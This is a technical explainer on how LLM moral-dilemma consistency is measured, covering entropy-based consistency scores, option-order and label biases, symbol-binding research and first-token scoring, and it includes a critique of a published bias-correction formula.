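The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if a form's probabilities equal the average and grows as they move away from it. The average of this divergence over the forms is the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, and consistency is one minus this average.

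A model might be certain of its answer under all six forms of the dilemma, but choose to confront the brother under five and to keep the secret under one. The average probability of confronting him is then 5/6. Each of the five forms has a divergence of $\log_2(6/5)$, or 0.263 bits, and the sixth has $\log_2 6$, or 2.585 bits. Their mean is 0.65, so the consistency is 0.35. That is a steep penalty for one different answer in six, though an agreement count is even stricter and scores this dilemma zero.

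A model that chooses between the two options with equal probability under all six forms gets a perfect consistency score of 1, because the divergences are zero. The score measures only whether the probabilities stay the same when the form changes, so it means little unless it is reported with the entropy.

Splitting the logarithm in the formula for $C$ shows how the measures fit together:

$$\text{marginal entropy} = (1 - C) + \text{average form-specific entropy}$$

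All of a model's variation is therefore either disagreement between forms of the question or indecision within a single form. The table shows the amount of each for six invented models, all given the dilemma of the unfaithful brother.

| How the model answers | Marginal likelihood of confronting | Marginal entropy | Form-specific entropy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% for confronting, every form | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
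| 51% for confronting, every form | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 83% for confronting, every form | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Certain, five forms for confronting and one against | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 90% for whichever action comes first | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Certain, always for the action that comes first | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth models have the same marginal likelihood and marginal entropy, so the average alone can't distinguish them. One leans towards the confrontation in every version of the question, while the other gives a firm answer six times but contradicts itself once.

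Dividing the entropy this way requires randomly sampled replies. In an appendix, Scherrer and colleagues repeated the survey on six models at temperature 0, where a model always gives the same answer to a given form of the question. The form-specific entropy is then zero, and all the marginal entropy counts as disagreement between forms. Yuan and colleagues also ran their four-prompt test at temperature 0, so it can't distinguish a model that strongly favors different answers under different wordings from one that is nearly evenly split and changes its answer after a slight shift in probability.

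### What the 2023 models did

On low-ambiguity scenarios, most of the 28 models gave a high probability to the action annotators preferred. On high-ambiguity scenarios, most were uncertain, as the researchers had expected. The researchers plotted each model by its consistency and its form-specific entropy, with dividing lines at 0.6 and 0.7.

The threshold for calling a model consistent is lenient. Suppose a model is certain of its answer under each of six question forms, but in 60% of scenarios it answers one form differently from the other five. Its consistency score drops by 0.65 in each of those scenarios and averages 0.61 overall. The model still counts as consistent, although its answers agree across all six forms in only 40% of scenarios.

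The plot was most useful for the models that did badly on the easy cases. Six small models were unusually undecided on those cases, for two different reasons. OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 were certain but inconsistent. The researchers read their replies and found that the answers changed with the order of the options and from one template to another. Google's flan-t5-small and the two smallest BLOOMZ models, from the BigScience project, were consistent but uncertain, giving roughly the same middling probabilities under every form of the question. Better prompts might have helped the OpenAI models but would have done little for the others, which had no firm answer to bring out.

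In separate analyses of each template, the three OpenAI models, the larger text-davinci-001, and Cohere's command-medium were sensitive to option order under all three. The Repeat template has no letters, so neither label bias nor a failure of symbol binding can explain the effect there. These models apparently responded to the option's position.

Most models were also less certain under the Compare template than under the other two. This fits what Yuan and colleagues found a year later with other models and slightly different yes-or-no questions. Scherrer and colleagues conjecture that the small OpenAI models shifted between templates because questions like A/B and Repeat are more common than questions like Compare in the data used for fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. That is plausible, but the survey didn't test it, and OpenAI had not disclosed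 the data. Researchers could test it on models whose training data is public, by counting how often each kind of question occurs, or by training a model on more comparisons and running the survey again. A bias towards "yes" or "no" would produce some of the same pattern even if the data contained plenty of comparisons.

Seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2, showed clear preferences even in the high-ambiguity scenarios. Their marginal entropy averaged 0.7 bits, which the researchers translate as a split of roughly 80/20. That is correct for a single scenario, but an average of 0.7 can also come from a model that is certain in 30% of scenarios and evenly split in the other 70%. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences produced these clear preferences. That can't be the whole explanation, because flan-t5-xl is one of the seven and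 had no such training.

These results all describe models from the first half of 2023. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) repeated the procedure in November 2025 with the same templates and orders and ten replies per form. They tested 22 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios, some of them lightly rewritten. The median probability of the rule-breaking action was below 0.5 for 19 models and below 0.25 for newer releases from most companies, so the uncertainty seen in 2023 has largely gone. Sauter and Schirmer switched off the newer models' explicit reasoning for comparability, but the results changed little when they checked with reasoning on.

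Sauter and Schirmer don't measure consistency across question forms, but a low average probability of the rule-breaking action limits how much the answers can differ between forms. The six forms have equal weight, so each form on which a model favors breaking the rule adds at least half of one sixth, or about 0.08, to the average. If the average is lower, the model must favor keeping the rule on all six forms. At an average of 0.25, it could still choose to break the rule with certainty on one form. The newer models are therefore probably more consistent than their predecessors on many scenarios, though the published medians don't establish by how much.

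Probabilities can also reveal shifts that don't cross 50%, which a count of reversed recommendations misses. In one scenario, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer added a statement that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Across additions of this kind, and others that described the victims' suffering or made them relatives, most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

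### Choices that shape the result

Each of these measures depends on choices that could have been made differently, even though they look more objective than a count. The first such choice is the temperature. When the scores of two options differ by one point, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the entropy from 0.84 bits to 0.53. By the researchers' threshold, the model goes from uncertain to certain, although its scores haven't changed. Scherrer and colleagues chose temperature 1 because it leaves the model's own probabilities undistorted. That is a sensible convention, but a chatbot's answers will vary less at a lower temperature and more at a higher one.

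With five replies per form, an estimated likelihood can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. A model equally likely to choose either option will give five identical replies in about 6% of forms, and its estimated probabilities will differ between forms by chance alone. Averaged over the possible outcomes, its estimated form-specific entropy is about 0.83 and its estimated consistency about 0.86, although the true value of both is 1. With ten replies, the estimates rise to about 0.92 and 0.94. The bias is modest, but it makes undecided models look more certain and less consistent than they are. It is larger for the low-ambiguity half of the survey, which had fewer replies.

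When a company makes a model's token scores available, reading the probabilities from them avoids the noise. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did this for MoralChoice in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, using three small open models and GPT-4.1. They added up the probabilities of the different ways to write "A" or "B", then averaged each action's probability over both orders of the options.

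**Averaging over orders.** Averaging over both orders keeps a position bias from favouring either action, but even with exact probabilities, the bias still pulls the average towards an even split. Suppose the confrontation's score is two points above the secret's, which gives it a probability of 88%, and being listed first adds three points to either action. The confrontation then gets 99% when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 63%, well short of 88%, and a stronger bias would bring it closer to 50%.

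This makes Shaw and colleagues' results harder to interpret. They put a short unrelated passage, such as a description of a foul smell, before each scenario and measured how the probability of the rule-keeping action changed. In low-ambiguity scenarios, unpleasant passages lowered it by more than 30% on average for Llama-3.2-3B. The passage may have weakened the model's preference for the better action. It may also have made the model rely more on position, which would lower the average too. Separate results for each option order would help distinguish these effects. Pleasant and neutral passages also lowered the probability for this model, so general disruption seems at least as likely an explanation as mood.

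Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that different weights for the question templates can lead to different conclusions, and leave the choice to the analyst. If a model recommends the confrontation 80% of the time under A/B and Repeat but 20% under Compare, equal weights give 60%. An analyst who thinks A/B and Repeat both ask "which?" might give them half the weight together and the other half to Compare, which asks "yes or no?". That gives 50%, or no preference. Dropping Compare as unnatural gives 80%. The ideal weights would reflect how people ask in practice, but hardly anyone with a real dilemma asks for a one-letter answer.

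The researchers record 0.5 for a form without a valid reply, which can distort both measures. Suppose a model recommends the confrontation with certainty under four forms and refuses to answer the two Compare forms. Its consistency drops to 0.68 and its form-specific entropy rises to 0.33, even though it has never contradicted itself. The distortion runs the other way when a model refuses nine times out of ten and answers once, because the one valid reply counts as complete certainty.

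Most of the 2023 models gave few invalid replies, but five of them, including GPT-3.5 and two of the small OpenAI models, refused comparatively often in high-ambiguity scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer kept the 0.5 rule, after using a second language model to sort replies that their matching rules couldn't place. For most of their models, refusals and invalid replies together stayed below 5%. It is safer to report refusal as a third outcome.

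### Averaging or discarding

The unanimity filter of Yuan and colleagues drops every dilemma on which a model's answers differ across question forms. It can rank values in the opposite order from averaging. Suppose a model is given ten dilemmas between truth and loyalty, each in six question forms, and answers with certainty every time.

| Number of dilemmas | Forms that favor truth | Average for truth | Does the filter keep them? |
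|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 of 6 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 of 6 | 0 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | No |

The filter keeps four dilemmas, and the model chooses truth in three of them, so truth ranks ahead of loyalty, 75% to 25%. Averaging over all ten dilemmas puts loyalty ahead, 60% to 40%.

Which method is more accurate depends on why the model's answer to the sixth form differs from its other five. If the model answers "no" to one of the Compare forms whatever the actions are, the other five forms are good evidence that it favors loyalty in those six dilemmas, and the filter discards that evidence. If the model instead picked the first option every time in all six dilemmas, each would average 0.5 and truth would score 60% overall. The filter's 75% would then be the better summary of the choices that depended on truth or loyalty, although it rests on only four dilemmas.

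A strict filter also works badly with sampled replies. A model that favors an action 99% of the time under every form has only a 55% chance of picking it in all 60 replies. Researchers who sample therefore need a threshold, and Scherrer and colleagues define a strong preference as a marginal likelihood of at least 0.75. A model that always picks the same action under a given form reaches this threshold when at least five of the six forms agree. All ten dilemmas in the table meet it, seven for loyalty and three for truth.

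## Symbol binding: attaching a choice to its letter

The cause of a model's conflicting answers determines whether to average or discard them. One possible cause is a mistake in matching the choice to its letter, which has nothing to do with the dilemma. For example, a model could select confronting the unfaithful brother but answer with the letter for keeping his secret.

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the skill that prevents this mistake "multiple choice symbol binding", which they describe as the ability to associate each option with the symbol that represents it. But their measure counts a model as capable of symbol binding if its answers don't depend on the order of the options. That is a different property, since a model can match letters to options perfectly and still prefer whichever option comes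 first. Yuan and colleagues carried over this ambiguity when they used reversed prompts to examine symbol binding.

### Plurality agreement

Before 2022, researchers usually tested models on multiple-choice questions without showing them the options. They computed how probable each answer's text was as a continuation of the question and took the most probable one. An answer could lose just because its wording was unusual. Robinson and colleagues proposed listing the options with letters and having the model return a letter, as nearly everyone now does.

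Asking a model to answer by letter only works if it can connect each letter to its option. Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's main model of 2020, a question with the options "Pizza", "Lollipop" and "French beans", and it favored "A", for pizza. When they put French beans first and pizza last, it still favored "A", which now stood for French beans.

To measure this, they put a question to the model with its options in every possible order and count how often each option wins. With $n$ options there are $n!$ orders, so a question with four options takes 24 prompts. The proportion of plurality agreement is

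$$\text{PPA} = \frac{\text{orders in which the most frequent answer wins}}{n!}$$

and a model's score is the average over all questions. The measure ignores whether the answers are correct, which makes it usable for dilemmas.

Robinson and colleagues applied it to seven now-obsolete models, with between 1.5 and 178 billion parameters, on 100 four-option science questions. Codex and the largest InstructGPT had by far the highest agreement. Codex is GPT-3 with further training on computer code, and InstructGPT is GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 itself scored about half as high. GPT-2, a smaller InstructGPT and CodeParrot, which is GPT-2 with further training on code, all scored close to 25%.

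The 25% that the paper calls the random baseline is the lowest possible score. A model that always answers "A" gets 25%, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. A model that guessed at random each time would get roughly 36%, because one of the four options would nearly always get more than six of the 24 guesses. The three weakest models' answers must therefore have depended almost entirely on the options' letters or positions, not on random guessing.

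The benefit of showing the options depended on this ability. On the full set of 500 science questions, GPT-3 got 41.4% right when it answered with letters and up to 57.4% with the older method. Codex got 83.0% with letters and at most 65.6% with the older method.

With two options, as in most moral dilemmas, there are only two orders. Either the same action wins in both, and the question scores 1, or each action wins once, and it scores 0.5. If $a$ is the agreement rate between a prompt and its reversal, the average is

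$$a \cdot 1 + (1-a) \cdot 0.5 = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

so the 96.1% agreement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals a plurality agreement of about 0.98. The two numbers contain the same information, but the second looks better, and the difference grows as models get worse. A model that always answers "Action A" has an agreement rate of zero and a plurality agreement of 0.5, and a model that guesses gets 0.75.

### Choosing an option, then finding its letter

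Robinson and colleagues looked only at answers. Later researchers have examined what happens inside a model between reading the options and printing a letter.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A mechanism called attention copies information from the hidden states of earlier tokens to those of later ones, and the last token's hidden state in the top layer determines the scores for the next token. The evidence so far suggests that a model answers a multiple-choice question in roughly this way:

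1. It reads the options in order and builds up information about how well each one answers the question.
2. It settles on one option and represents it by its place in the list, such as "the second one".
3. At the end of the prompt, where the reply is about to begin, attention fetches the label that belongs to that place.
4. The remaining layers raise that label's score above all others.

Symbol binding, the third step, attaches the model's choice to its letter. In the dilemma about the brother, a model that favors the confrontation would select the first position and retrieve "A" in the direct prompt, then select the second position and retrieve "B" in the reversed prompt.

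An ordinary exam question can't isolate symbol binding, because a wrong letter may mean that the model didn't know the answer. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, avoided this problem by putting the answer in the prompt. A typical question reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and lists four colors. When asked for the word itself, every model they tested named the right color every time, so any wrong letter had to come from the multiple-choice format. They moved the right answer through all four positions and used three sets of labels: A to D, 1 to 4, and the odd sequence Q, Z, R, X. Many of the models answered perfectly or nearly so, although none had more than 8 billion parameters. Those same models did far worse on two ordinary benchmarks, so their errors there must have come mostly from the difficulty of the questions.

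The researchers used activation patching to find where the model determines the letter. They ran a model on two versions of a question, one with yellow as option A and the other with yellow as option B. They then repeated the first run but replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with the state saved from the second run. If the model then answered "B", that hidden state contained what determines the letter. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, the replacement changed the answer only from layer 24 onward. A single one of layer 24's 32 attention heads produced most of the effect at that layer.

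Results with unusual labels suggest that the model finds the answer's position and its letter in separate steps. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers first favored A, B, C or D, none of which was in the prompt, and the model switched to the right label only at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

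They also tracked when the skill appears by testing copies of Olmo 7B saved at different points in training. The model's score on the color questions rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The differences between the letters' scores were still small then and kept growing afterwards. Even in the finished model, these differences stayed small on benchmarks it found hard, where a slight bias toward a letter can change the answer even if the model binds letters correctly.

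In *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (January 2026), Wong, Nouwen and Gatt looked at earlier points in the prompt, testing Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on color questions and 2,365 elementary science questions. Their main tool was the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. If a probe works on questions it was not trained on, the hidden state contains the information, though the model may not use it.

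Wong and colleagues' probe could already identify the winning option at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". They then shuffled the labels but left the options in place, so that the third option might be called A. At that line break, the probe could still identify the winning option's position but no longer its letter. Just before the reply, it could identify the letter but not the position. This is good evidence that the two models represent the winning option first by its position and later by its letter.

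Patching gave less tidy results. Wong and colleagues measured its effect with a score called faithfulness,

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the score of the original answer's letter in the original ("clean") run, in a run on an altered ("corrupt") prompt, and in the altered run with patched hidden states. Zero means that the patch did nothing, and one means that it fully restored the original letter's score. Patching the part of the hidden state that the probe reads had almost no effect at the line break after the options, and an effect above one at the last token before the reply. The early information about the winner is therefore present, but the experiment doesn't show that the model relies on it there. The model may also hold the same information at other tokens, in which case changing it at one would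 do little.

Another result suggests that some connection to the letter exists well before the reply begins, which doesn't fit a clean split between content and letter. Wong and colleagues took the signal that marks an option as correct, which appears at the line break after that option, and inserted it into a prompt with the labels swapped. The signal restored 87% of the difference in Llama when inserted after the option with the same letter, but none when inserted after the option with the same text.

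Both studies used small models and questions with a right answer, and Wong and colleagues did not test for position or label bias. If the account is right, though, a bias toward the first position could affect which option the model chooses, before any label matters, and a bias toward the letter A could act after the model has chosen.

### Training a model to bind

If failed binding causes order sensitivity, training a model to bind better should make its answers more stable. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*.

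They first trained the models on multiple-choice questions with only the correct letter as the target. The smaller model got 54.6% right on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Its score rose to 65.7% when the researchers moved every correct answer to position A, and fell to 45.6% when they moved every correct answer to B. They define a model's selection bias as the average size of these changes across all positions. For this model, it was 7.7 points.

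Adding the text of the correct option to the training target was not enough, and in the larger model it made the bias worse. The most successful method also trained the model to give a low probability to wrong answers, each made by joining the text of an incorrect option to a randomly chosen letter.

| Llama-2-7B on MMLU | Trained on letters only | Trained with wrong pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bias, in points | 7.7 | 2.7 |
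| Plurality agreement | 78.9% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy | 54.6% | 55.0% |

The training removed about two thirds of the selection bias, but the model's answers still changed with the order of the options almost as often as before. The gap between its plurality agreement and 100% shrank by less than a tenth.

This is possible because selection bias measures only an overall lean. Suppose a model always picks the first option in ten dilemmas and always picks the second in ten others. The leans cancel out, so its overall bias is zero, but its recommendation changes with the order in all twenty.

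Much of the remaining instability probably came from questions the model couldn't answer. The letters-only model got 44% of science and engineering questions right, with a plurality agreement of 71%. On social science the figures were 63% and 82%, and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, they were 80% and 93%. The pattern doesn't hold perfectly across all subjects, but it fits the idea that a model's answers are less stable when it has no clear favorite. Dilemmas may often leave a model without one, and better binding wouldn't change that.

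Xue and colleagues argue that weak binding causes selection bias, partly because their measures of the two moved in opposite directions in 11 of 12 comparisons when they changed the training target. But plurality agreement, the binding measure, also falls when a model favors a position or a letter, so the measures would move in opposite directions even if binding played no role. The successful method also doesn't test binding alone. Its negative examples can include a wrong answer paired with its own letter, so the model also learns which answers are wrong.

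### The first token and the full answer

All these experiments read the letter from the first token of the reply. Many researchers test models this way because it takes a single step and gives exact probabilities. They compare the scores of "A" and "B" and take the higher one, even if the model would print a different token.

If a chatbot begins with "Sure" or declines to answer, as it may, the scores of "A" and "B" describe a reply that the model was not about to give. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, that the token "A" is an English word, so a reply such as "A possible answer could be C" begins with the wrong label.

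The gap between a model's first-token choice and the choice in its written reply varies widely between models. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared the two in six open models, using 414 questions from opinion surveys. They differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama-2 chat model and in 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained part of the difference. On MMLU, the smallest Llama-2 model declined every question in the subject "moral scenarios", while the first-token method recorded an answer to each. An example of the answer format in the prompt could also skew the first-token results. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama-2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

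The method also affects how sensitive a model appears to option order. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options of MMLU questions and computed the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the model chooses the same option every time.

| Model | First token and written answer differ | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
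| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Where the first token and the written answer often disagreed, the written answers were clearly more stable. Some of that stability may mean little, because a model that refuses to answer in every order is perfectly consistent. On the opinion questions, the smallest Llama-2 model refused about half the time, and its written answers were also far more consistent than its first tokens.

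Cappelletti and colleagues tried to make the first token more reliable by having each model continue from the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", as if it had already written them. This raised the accuracy of seven of eight models on Moral Stories, a test of moral decision-making with right answers. Llama-3.1-8B went from 87.0% to 93.2%, so nearly half of its apparent moral errors disappeared without any change to the model. But the eighth, Gemma-7B, fell from 77.5% to 64.3%, so the added words are also phrasing that can change an answer.

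Yuan and colleagues' four-prompt test largely avoids the problem because it uses the model's written reply. The first token would not show which option the model chose anyway, since both permitted answers, "Action A" and "Action B", begin with the same word. The problem is greater for studies that read probabilities directly, as Shaw and colleagues did with MoralChoice.

### Does reversing two options test binding?

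Low agreement between a prompt and its reversal is poor evidence that binding has failed, because a bias toward a position or a letter also lowers agreement, as does a lack of preference. A model that favors neither action will contradict itself about half the time if it picks at random, or every time if a slight bias toward the first position decides its answer.

High agreement is more informative. If a model's letters had nothing to do with the actions they stood for, and it answered "A" with probability $p$ in either order, the two replies would name the same action with probability

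$$2p(1-p)$$

which is never more than 50%. An agreement rate of 96.1% therefore requires letters that depend on the actions. Strictly speaking, it doesn't require the right letters. A model that always gave the other action's letter would agree with itself in every dilemma, and researchers would record the opposite of each choice. That is unlikely with two plainly labelled actions, but agreement alone can't rule it out.

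A cleaner test would make the choice for the model. The prompt would say that the woman has decided to confront her brother, list the two actions, and ask only for the label of the one she has chosen. A second version would say she has decided to keep the secret. Listing the actions in both orders for each version would give four prompts per dilemma, each with a right answer.

| Model | Original and reversed direct prompts | Label of a stated action |
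|---|---|---|
| Firm preference, binds correctly | Same action | Right 4 times in 4 |
| Chooses whatever comes first, binds correctly | Different actions | Right 4 times in 4 |
| No preference and picks at random, binds correctly | Same action half the time | Right 4 times in 4 |
| Cannot bind and always answers "A" | Different actions | Right 2 times in 4 |
| Always gives the other action's letter | Same action | Right 0 times in 4 |

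The second row assumes that the pull toward the first position disappears once the model no longer has to choose. If it doesn't, the model will answer "A" too often here too, and the test can't distinguish a very strong pull from a failure to bind. If the prompt repeats an action word for word, the model can also find the label by matching text, so it would be worth adding a version that describes the action in other words.

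Researchers could run this test on the dilemmas where a model changed its answer when the options were reversed. If the model names the right label nearly every time, failed binding is unlikely to explain those changes, and researchers would have to look for a bias toward a position or a letter, or for options the model rates almost equally.

Two existing experiments come close. The color questions of Wiegreffe and colleagues work on the same principle, but with facts and one-word options. The prompts in which Yuan and colleagues ranked one value above the other also require the model to work out which action serves the favored value and to be willing to follow the instruction. A failure at either step, or in binding, could explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its original choice under such a prompt.

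Large models from 2024 onwards would probably do well on the cleaner test, since much smaller ones managed four options and unfamiliar labels in the color tests. The smallest models in the four-prompt test, such as Qwen2-0.5B, might not. Longer options could also make the task harder, as Robinson and colleagues suspected when Codex did worse with letters on a benchmark where some options were unusually long. The actions in a moral dilemma are often full sentences, such as "She decides to keep the secret to protect her brother's marriage," so a model that always matches "yellow" and "grey" to the right letters might still make mistakes with them.

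## Telling a preferred place from a preferred letter

A model may match letters to actions correctly and still change its recommendation when the two actions swap places. It could be favoring a place in the list or a letter, and the reversed prompt can't show which, because it changes each action's place and letter together.

Exam-style tests have the same problem. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answers to questions about teaching through all four positions. Some models avoided option D, but the paper acknowledges that this method can't show whether they were avoiding the letter or the last position.

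### Three ways to exchange two options

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, separated place from letter by changing the prompt in three different ways. They gave the MoralChoice scenarios to 12 models, all since replaced by newer ones. Applied to the dilemma about the brother, their prompts look like this:

| Prompt | First line | Second line | What changes for the confrontation |
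|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Confront him | B. Keep the secret | |
| Text swap | A. Keep the secret | B. Confront him | Place and letter |
| Label swap | B. Confront him | A. Keep the secret | Letter only |
| Line swap | B. Keep the secret | A. Confront him | Place only |

The text swap is the ordinary reversed prompt. For each swap, the consistency score is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the same action as in the original prompt. (One sentence in the paper has the model's letter staying the same instead, but the results only make sense if the action does.)

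The next table shows what three very simple models would pick.

| The model always picks | Original | Text swap | Label swap | Line swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confronting him | Confront | Confront (passes) | Confront (passes) | Confront (passes) |
| The first line | Confront | Secret (fails) | Confront (passes) | Secret (fails) |
| The line labelled A | Confront | Secret (fails) | Secret (fails) | Confront (passes) |

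A model that always picks the same line, whether first or last, passes only the label swap, and a model that always picks the same letter, whether A or B, passes only the line swap. A model that picks at random scores about 50% on all three tests.

### Place-followers and letter-followers

In the high-ambiguity scenarios, some real models came close to these extremes.

| Model | Text swap | Label swap | Line swap |
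|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 18.7% | 10.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2-70b | 20.9% | 11.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-2b | 31.9% | 88.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.9% | 51.3% | 73.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 87.6% | 87.9% | 86.3% |

Llama-2-13b appeared to favor a letter, and Zhou and colleagues report that it tended to choose B whatever B stood for. Gemma-2b appeared to favor a place in the order instead. Mixtral-8x7B kept its choice about 87% of the time under every swap, so neither place nor letter affected its choice much.

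The researchers repeated the test with the labels C and D, which helps check these readings. Gemma-2b scored 37.2%, 88.1% and 32.2%, almost the same pattern as before, as expected if the letters did not affect its answers. Llama-2-13b scored 65.7%, 46.2% and 60.6%, so its strong preference depended on the letters A and B. Llama-2-70b kept its pattern and apparently favored one letter in each pair.

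A preference for a place and a preference for a letter can also counteract each other, in which case the reversed prompt may reveal neither. In the low-ambiguity scenarios, GPT-3.5 kept its choice 90.8% of the time under the text swap and 98.3% under the line swap, but only 46.6% under the label swap. So in at least 42% of these scenarios, GPT-3.5 changed its action only under the label swap.

A simple model of the scores shows how this can happen. Let $s$ be the model's stance, $p$ its pull toward the first line and $l$ its pull toward the letter A. If the three simply add up, the confrontation leads the secret by

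| Prompt | Lead of the confrontation | With $s=3$, $p=-2$, $l=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $s+p+l$ | 3 |
| Text swap | $s-p-l$ | 3 |
| Label swap | $s+p-l$ | −1 |
| Line swap | $s-p+l$ | 7 |

The invented numbers in the last column describe a model that prefers confronting the brother but is also biased toward the last line and the letter A. In ordinary prompts the last line is labeled B, so these two biases cancel and reversing the actions has no effect. When the labels are exchanged, the last line is labeled A, and the two biases together outweigh the preference for confronting the brother.

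The published percentages also fit another explanation. Both the label swap and the line swap print B above A, and GPT-3.5 may have handled that unusual order badly, choosing one letter or one place whenever it appeared. Token scores from all four prompts would help, because a researcher could solve for the stance and both pulls, then check whether the original and text-swap leads add up to the same total as the other two. If they don't, the pulls are not simply additive. Zhou and colleagues read token probabilities for their ten open models, but they report only agreement rates for the swaps.

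### Other labels, no labels, examples and reasoning

The table gives GPT-3.5's consistency under several other conditions, averaged over the three swaps, except that without labels the only possible swap is the order of the two texts. "Examples" means the prompt began with some answered questions, and "reasoning" means the model had to think step by step before choosing.

| | A/B labels | C/D labels | No labels |
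|---|---|---|---|
| High ambiguity | 53.9% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| with examples | 78.9% | 74.3% | 86.5% |
| with reasoning | 59.4% | 71.0% | 70.7% |
| Low ambiguity | 78.3% | 43.0% | 96.9% |
| with examples | 97.7% | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| with reasoning | 83.8% | 87.3% | 91.3% |

Changing the option letters to C and D made GPT-3.5's answers more consistent in ambiguous scenarios and much less consistent in clear ones, which surprised the researchers. Evidently, replacing the letters does not remove their influence on the answers.

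Removing the labels left GPT-3.5 about as sensitive to the place of each action as before. It scored 73.2% on the line swap in ambiguous scenarios and 98.3% in clear ones, against 71.6% and 96.9% without labels. This comparison is fairer than one with the averages for labelled prompts, because only the place of each action changes in both the line swap and the unlabelled prompt. The averages make removing the labels look like a large improvement because they also include the label swap, which can't be applied to an unlabelled prompt.

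Examples helped in every setting. Step-by-step reasoning helped only when the options had labels, and in clear scenarios it lowered consistency from 96.9% to 91.3%. GPT-3.5 wrote a new argument for each prompt, and two arguments about the same case can reach different conclusions.

### A corrected score

Zhou and colleagues also proposed a single score, which they call mitigated symmetric moral consistency, or tSMC, to show how consistent a model is once the effects of both biases are gone. Write $P_T$, $P_L$ and $P_W$ for the consistency rates under the text, label and whole-line swaps. Position bias inflates $P_L$, so the method measures that bias by how far $P_L$ lies from the other two rates. Label bias inflates $P_W$, and the method treats it the same way:

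$$D_{\text{pos}} = K(P_L, P_T) + K(P_L, P_W), \qquad D_{\text{lab}} = K(P_W, P_T) + K(P_W, P_L)$$

where $K(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for two outcomes. The corrected score is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[P_T(1-\alpha(D_{\text{pos}}+D_{\text{lab}})) + P_L(1-\alpha(D_{\text{lab}}-D_{\text{pos}})) + P_W(1-\alpha(D_{\text{pos}}-D_{\text{lab}}))\big]$$

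with $\alpha$ set to 0.1. For Llama-2-13b in the ambiguous scenarios, $D_{\text{pos}}$ is about 1.75 and $D_{\text{lab}}$ about 2.90, which gives:

| Swap | Measured | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| Label | 10.7% | 9.5% |
| Line | 90.0% | 100.4% |
| Average | 39.8% | 39.9% |

Llama-2-13b's 90.0% should be corrected downward, because it reflects the model's preference for a letter, but the formula raises it past 100%. The signs appear to be reversed. $D_{\text{lab}}$ should reduce the line-swap rate that label bias inflates, but the formula subtracts a negative amount and so increases it. The formula also raises Gemma-2b's inflated label-swap rate from 88.2% to 92.8%. Even with the right signs, a correction of this size would lower Llama-2-13b's 90.0% only to about 80%.

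The method does not fix the value of $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is zero, the score is a plain average of the three rates, and larger values move each rate further from its measured value. At 0.3, Llama-2-13b's text-swap rate becomes −7% and its line-swap rate becomes 121%, but the average is still about 40% because the errors nearly cancel.

The paper also mentions normalizing the three rates for each model before calculating the divergences, but doesn't explain how. The figures above omit this step. If the rates are scaled to add up to one, which is one plausible reading, the 90.0% still rises to about 100%.

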